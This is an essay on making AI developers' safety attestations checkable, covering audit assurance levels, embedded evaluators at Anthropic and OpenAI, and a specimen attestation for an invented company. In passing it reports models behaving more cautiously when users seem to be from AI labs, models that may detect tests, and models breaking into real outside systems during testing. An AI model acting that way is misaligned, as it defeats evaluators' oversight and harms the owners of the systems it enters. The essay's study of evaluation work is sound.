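None of the leading laboratories appears to publish a scored record of its own safety predictions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, describes the closest equivalent, which is a correction. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, and retroactively changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The earlier rating can't be scored because it was expressed in words rather than as a number.

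Surveys of a laboratory's own staff are a poor substitute for a record. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February survey on automated research and noted that METR's earlier studies had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Levels of assurance for audits

Readers who cannot wait years for a track record can ask how closely an outsider has checked the developer's claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company provides and examines the company as a whole, including its security and how it makes decisions.

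| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a view of company-wide risk | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider checks than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

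The last row matters most to anyone who reads an audit today. At the two feasible levels, an auditor cannot rule out that the company has deceived them about something material. An auditor who states the level openly tells readers this, much as a financial auditor does by offering limited rather than reasonable assurance.

The levels describe how thoroughly the auditor looked but don't include percentages. Someone could add percentages later by recording how often findings at each level turned out to be wrong. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical problems well, but their employers also stand to gain if audits become standard.

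### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators office space, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

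OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with pilots for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal.

| Assessment | Access | Limits on what readers see |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment findings | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, and redacted nothing |
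| METR's November assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic | A private Risk Report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within set limits | Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work |

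Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that the written terms of METR's October review were harsher, but their readers lost no information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers speed up. The explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the trade-off will recur, because evaluators who see more of a company's secrets will have more evidence that they cannot publish.

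METR was at least allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. This permission is valuable because it helps readers distinguish conclusions they can check from those they have to take on trust. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgement, and METR has no more of a scored record than the developers do. It could build one by attaching predictions to its own reports.

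Evaluators can also reveal when a company sounds surer in public than in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the speedup had already passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement could be true and still leave readers much more certain than Anthropic was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

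OpenAI's pilots are narrower. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the pilots may satisfy the White House accord but finds that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

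Transluce negotiated some good protections. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace. It will publish a list of what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because OpenAI used Astra internally for weeks before releasing it.

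Working inside a company can also make evaluators reluctant to criticise it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries about evaluators who go to staff drinks on Fridays and make friends. But he also insists that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. Companies could reduce the danger by rotating evaluators and adopting the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor.

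### Whether employees' doubts reach readers

Evaluators learn much of what they need from employees, so it matters what happens to employees who talk to them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company gave its own account a week later, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) presents it alongside the researchers' account.

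OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. In a letter, the three said that Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

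A company may legitimately dismiss people who leak secrets, but OpenAI has not said what the three researchers disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals can discourage candour. Other employees do not know which disclosures could get them dismissed, so someone with doubts about an attestation has a reason to tell an evaluator less. The researchers said they feared this effect.

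OpenAI's November pilots set clearer but restrictive rules. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learned informally.

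The nuclear laboratories' red teams, by contrast, can interview staff without telling management first. Employees who must go through management to express doubts about its attestation will often keep quiet. So if an assessment made under that requirement mentions no dissent, this is only weak evidence that nobody dissented.

### Whether auditors can keep pace

Outside checks may also be too slow. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, but OpenAI replaced Astra after about eleven weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Staffing also limits outside checks. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they do not understand.

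Checking is also harder when a model's behaviour depends on who is testing it. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the person. An evaluator who works inside the company may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

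Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because most are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too. She is right about most current claims, but resolvable predictions are one way to make future claims precise enough to check.

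Auditors can partly solve the problem of pace by studying how a company works as well as what each model does, because a company's procedures probably change more slowly than its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. For findings that do go out of date, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each one and withdraw it automatically when an important assumption fails.

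Auditors who lack time to check every claim can also check a random sample, chosen after the officer has signed. If an attestation contains 40 factual claims and four are false, an auditor who checks ten has a 70% chance of finding at least one false claim. Since the company cannot know which ten the auditor will choose, it has a reason to get all 40 right.

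## Drafting and judging an attestation

An auditor can spot-check an attestation only if its wording separates claims about records from claims about judgement. The examples below do this for an invented company, Fennick, and its chatbot, Heron 2. Fennick cannot rule out that Heron 2 could help an amateur make a biological weapon, so it assumes the model could and relies on a safeguard to block such requests.

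The safeguard from the earlier calculations blocked all 30,000 harmful test requests. Allowing for a 10% chance that the tests were unrepresentative, the safety officer is about 86% confident that the safeguard fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests.

### Two bad drafts

Fennick's marketing department proposes this:

> We certify that Heron 2 is safe. Its safeguards block all requests for help with biological weapons.

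"Safe" is not limited to a version, use or end date, so it covers a customer's retrained copy in 2030 as much as the model Fennick tested. A court might read "certify" as a guarantee. The second sentence becomes false as soon as one request gets through. The officer expects ten people a year to send a total of 5,000 such requests. If the safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000, there is a 39% chance that at least one gets through within the year. If the tests were misleading, it is practically certain. Weighting these two cases by how likely she thinks each is, she would be signing a statement with a 45% chance of proving false within the year.

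The lawyers propose this instead:

> To the best of our knowledge, and subject to the inherent limitations of current evaluation methods, we have not identified evidence that Heron 2 poses an unacceptable risk. We cannot rule out that it may contribute to harm in some circumstances.

This commits the signer to almost nothing. It is false only if she knows of evidence that the risk is unacceptable, and Fennick decides what counts as unacceptable. Fennick could cite the second sentence after an attack and the first after a year without one. A company that had run no tests could sign the same words, although a court might then find them misleading. Fennick also gets no credit for the 30,000 tests it ran.

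### A better draft, clause by clause

> 1. This statement covers Heron 2, build 2.1, as we offer it to the public, with filter version 7 switched on. It covers requests for help in making a biological weapon. It does not cover copies that customers have retrained, use by our own staff, or theft of the model. It runs from 1 February to 31 July 2027.

A model's name is not enough to identify what a company tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model under two names. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and goes only to vetted users. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' evaluations have covered such restricted programmes less consistently than ordinary public release. Fennick would need a second statement if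 it started such a programme.

> 2. Between October 2026 and January 2027, forty contractors wrote 30,000 harmful requests, and we sent each one to this build. Our grading program recorded no failures. This was our only run on this build or any close variant.

The head of testing can check all this in the logs before signing, so the clause contains no "we believe". The clause's last sentence is there because a safeguard that fails on 1 in 10,000 requests has a 5% chance of a clean run. If Fennick ran the test ten times, with cosmetic changes between runs, it would have a 40% chance of at least one clean run to publish. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that nobody compels developers to disclose choices such as when to stop testing or what they count as a conclusive result.

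> 3. We followed version 4 of our safety framework, with one exception. The framework requires a second team to check 1,000 of the grading program's decisions before release. The team had checked 600 when we released Heron 2. It finished nine days later and found no errors.

The unqualified claim "we followed our framework" would have been false here, though the lapse was small. Readers can judge how much the lapse matters.

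> 4. I am about 86% confident that the safeguard fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of this kind. The test results alone would support 95% confidence, but in my judgement there is a 10% chance that our test requests differ from real ones in a way that matters.

Stating the two parts separately lets a reader replace the officer's guess with their own. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that the tests are unrepresentative would arrive at 71%.

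> 5. In my opinion, the chance that someone uses Heron 2 to carry out a successful biological attack in these six months is about 1 in 1,000, and probably between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200. This is Level C. I assume ten people a year will seriously try. The range reflects how much five weapons specialists disagreed about how often a dangerous answer would lead to a successful attack.

| Level | Chance of a successful attack during the statement's term |
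|---|---|
| A | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| D | Above 1 in 100 |

The earlier risk model gave one attack in about 700 years, or 1 in 1,400 over six months, which the officer rounds up. Her specialists' estimates ran from 1 in 200 to 1 in 5,000. These give a range of about 1 in 280 to 1 in 6,900, which she widens to round numbers.

Under Fennick's rule, the worst end of the range determines the level, so she cannot choose Level B just because her central estimate is close to it. But the rule gives her an incentive to narrow the range, so she should also publish the specialists' individual estimates.

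> 6. I have decided to release Heron 2 at this level of risk. I attach my reasons.

The chief executive signs this clause. The original form had the officer declare that the model "does not pose unacceptable risk", which combined an estimate with a decision about how much risk to accept. She can defend the estimate, but the decision belongs to the person with the authority to make it.

> 7. My main reasons for doubt, most important first, are that skilled attackers may write requests unlike ours (the 10% in clause 4), that the specialists' estimates differ by a factor of 25, and that the number of people who will try could easily be three times my figure.

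Each doubt has a size, which is what cheema found missing from Anthropic's account of its model's awareness of being tested.

> 8. Seven colleagues reviewed this statement. The head of our attack-testing team puts the chance that our requests are unrepresentative at 25% and advised us to delay the release. With her figure, my confidence in clause 4 would be 71% and the risk in clause 5 would be about 1 in 700. I attach her note unedited.

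Fennick could publish only those reviewer estimates that would move a stated confidence by at least ten points or change the level. Dissenters should be able to stay anonymous. In a section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment. That is a useful extra check, but it cannot replace a colleague's dissent, because Claude belongs to the family of models under review.

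> 9. By 31 March, an outside laboratory will write 3,000 requests without seeing ours and send them to this build. I am 90% confident that fewer than five will get through.

This prediction tests her biggest doubt. If her tests were representative, the laboratory should see at most 0.3 failures on average, so five would be extremely unlikely. It should see about 30 if the safeguard fails on 1 request in 100. Her 90% also has to match the 10% doubt in clause 4.

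> 10. This statement lapses on 31 July 2027. It lapses earlier if clause 9 proves wrong, if anyone publishes a method that reliably defeats the safeguard, if we change the model or the filter, or if someone steals the model. We will correct any error and announce any lapse within five working days.

Different people should sign different clauses:

| Clauses | Who signs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Head of testing | Controls the build records and test logs |
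| 3 | Head of internal audit | Did not carry out the steps in question |
| 4, 5, 7 and 9 | Safety officer | Made the judgements |
| 6 and 10 | Chief executive | Can release or withdraw the model |
| 8 | Safety officer and the dissenter | The dissenter confirms that the summary is fair |

The EU's code of practice divides responsibility similarly. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the executives who run research and products own the risk, and a board committee oversees it. A separate executive with no responsibility for products monitors it, and internal audit gives assurance. The officer fits the monitoring role, so she should not also run a product. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division as the part of the Code's commitment on responsibility that most needs clarifying. A company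 can settle its own division in practice by deciding who signs which clause.

### Questions for the reader

A regulator, board member or journalist can use the same structure to question someone else's attestation. European regulators can already demand answers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules.

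| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Which build did you test, and with which safeguards? | The company can name only the model |
| How many test runs came before this one? | Nobody kept count |
| How sure are you, and of what exactly? | A bare percentage, or "very low" with no definition |
| How large is your biggest doubt? | A list of limitations that would fit any model |
| Who disagreed? | "Nobody", after a difficult decision with many reviewers |
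| Who could have stopped the release? | Only people whose pay depends on it |
| Did your outside reviewer accept the reasoning or just the conclusion? | The company quotes one favourable sentence |
| What would make you withdraw this? | No event and no date |

Some published frameworks would do badly on these questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The question about reviewers can matter too, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

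A single warning sign proves little, since seven reviewers do sometimes agree. Unlike the other readers, board members can ask these questions before the release, when a bad answer can still delay it.

### New evidence a month later

In early March, an engineer discovers that 6,000 of the 30,000 test requests went to the previous build by mistake. A few days later, the outside laboratory reports to Fennick that 31 of its 3,000 requests got through.

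| Clause | After the engineer's discovery alone | After the laboratory's result |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Tests | False: the correct number is 24,000 | The corrected version stands |
| 3. Conduct | Stands, unless the framework required all 30,000 tests | No further change |
| 4. Safeguard | Confidence falls from 86% to 82% | Withdrawn: the failure rate is about 1 in 100 |
| 5. Risk | Stands: the estimate moves from 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 1,300 | Replaced: about 1 in 200, possibly 1 in 40, so Level D |
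| 9. Prediction | Still open | Wrong |
| 10. Lapse | Fennick must publish a correction | The whole statement lapses |

The engineer's discovery makes a signed fact false but barely affects the risk, while the laboratory's result overturns the risk judgement without making any statement about the tests false. If Fennick had signed only "Heron 2 is safe", outsiders could not have told a clerical error from a dangerous one.

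The officer gave this outcome a 10% chance, so its occurrence doesn't necessarily mean she was careless. Her dissenting colleague gave it 25%, so the result favours the colleague's estimate by a factor of 2.5. Fennick should give that colleague's next estimate more weight.

Anthropic made a similar correction in 2026. On 30 July, after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. The first scan had missed some transcripts, which the company came across in August while assembling material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. "We found three incidents in the transcripts we scanned" would still have been true after the fourth was found, but "there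 were three incidents" would not. Clause 2 of the specimen uses the safer form by reporting what the grading program recorded.

### After an attack

Suppose instead that the tests hold up, and in June someone uses Heron 2 to carry out an attack. The officer had put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen to honest forecasters, but readers would be right to become suspicious. Suppose that of every 20 companies that state a risk of 1 in 1,000, 19 are right and one has a risk of 1 in 20. After an attack, the chance that the company involved had understated its risk rises from 5% to about 72%.

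That leaves a 28% chance that Fennick's figure was right, so investigators need evidence from before the attack.

| Evidence | Suggests an honest estimate | Suggests an overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimates before release | Close to the published one | Much higher, or nobody made any |
| The attacker's method | New, or covered by a published doubt | Known to Fennick's testers and left out |
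| Test records | One run, as clause 2 states | Several failed runs before the clean one |
| Warnings after release | Fennick announced a lapse promptly | Fennick knew and let the statement stand |
| The officer's other predictions | About as many came true as she expected | Far fewer came true |

The private estimates are the best evidence. If the officer gave the board an estimate of 1 in 50 and the public an estimate of 1 in 1,000, no further analysis is needed. Whether the team anticipated the attacker's method is weaker evidence, because even a careful team can miss a new method, and a team can list every conceivable danger without being careful.

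A regulator can also pool statements from different companies. If it holds 50 statements that each put the risk at 1 in 1,000, and attacks follow two of them, it should stop trusting the figure. If all 50 were accurate and independent, the chance of two or more attacks would be about 1 in 800.

### What published templates leave out

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template based mainly on the EU Code. Neither document is meant to be a signed attestation, so some gaps are unsurprising.

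| Part of the specimen | METR's template | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions and safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Departures from the framework | In a separate assessment | In a separate assessment |
| Risk as a number | Optional | Optional |
| Confidence in the judgement | No | No |
| Dissent within the company | No | No |
| Forecasts | When models will reach the next risk tier | The same |
| Conditions that end the justification | Yes | Yes |
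| Named signers for each part | No | No |

In the template's forecasts, a developer fills in the percentage probability that its models will pass the current highest risk tier within a given number of months, along with early, middle and late dates. These forecasts would suit a scored record, since each one resolves. However, a developer can estimate the present model's risk in words alone, and the Code accepts "moderate" or "unlikely" as an estimate.

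Fennick should copy two requirements from the Code. Developers must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets officials see what a "failure" looked like. Developers must also set a safety margin that takes into account, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which a company can hardly do honestly without tracking how accurate its past judgements were.

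The specimen is stricter about timing than the European Commission's text. When something undermines a report, the Commission's text allows "a reasonable amount of time" to complete an update, and the five-day limit starts only once the company has confirmed that update. Fennick promises only to announce the lapse within five working days, which would be a tight deadline for a new risk assessment.

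On 4 November 2025, the Commission also published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields follow the Code's list, which includes the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, but not the probability that the company had previously given for such an event. Attaching the attestation in force on the day of the incident would supply that probability. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, says the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be, so Fennick should not rely on the legal reporting duty to determine when its statement has lapsed.

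Developers' and evaluators' wording has similar gaps. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for new biological weapons, which could mean 95% confidence or 60%. METR (2026) was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR did much better on scope, giving the date of its observations, describing its access and disclosing that Anthropic could review and edit the text. Jurkovic and colleagues also described the kinds of changes they had made after Anthropic's feedback, mostly minor points of wording. Fennick's outside laboratory should do the same.

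Hedged promises need similar care. For several thresholds, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations but "cannot make guarantees", for the valid reasons that attackers adapt and models may learn to detect tests. The hedge would be more useful if it named an event that would show the expectation had failed, as clause 10 does.

### Where lawyers would object

A lawyer's most obvious worry is that a plaintiff will use clause 5 to tell a jury that the company put the chance of a biological attack at 1 in 1,000 and released the model anyway. This danger is real, and companies that admitted weaknesses under Sarbanes-Oxley did fare worse. But if the officer made the estimate, it is probably in her emails, which a lawsuit can force Fennick to hand over. Fennick's position is easier to defend if it disclosed the risk than if it knew about the risk and wrote that the model was safe.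 Clause 5 also gives the basis for the officer's opinion, and *Omnicare* offers protection for doing so. If Fennick still finds publication too risky, it could send the full statement to a regulator and publish a shorter one, as long as the short version keeps the level and the number.

Lawyers will also want "to the best of my knowledge" in front of every clause, but it belongs in only a few places, such as a statement that no employee has reported a theft. In clause 2 it would only excuse the head of testing from reading the logs. An honest and reasonable miscount is unlikely to be ruinous under a law like SB 53, and clause 10 provides for prompt correction.

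The dissenter's note will cause more alarm because it gives plaintiffs a witness. But lawyers could still question her under oath if the note were left out. American law protects what employees tell the company's lawyers in confidence, but not the underlying facts. Fennick can therefore keep legal advice out of her note and let her write about the tests.

The objection to clause 10 is the hardest to answer. If the statement lapses overnight, customers whose contracts depend on it may be able to end them, so managers will be tempted to deny that anything has triggered a lapse. Fennick should agree with customers beforehand on what a lapse means, for instance that new sign-ups stop while existing customers keep a restricted service for 30 days. It should also let someone outside management, such as the laboratory in clause 9, declare that a lapse has occurred.
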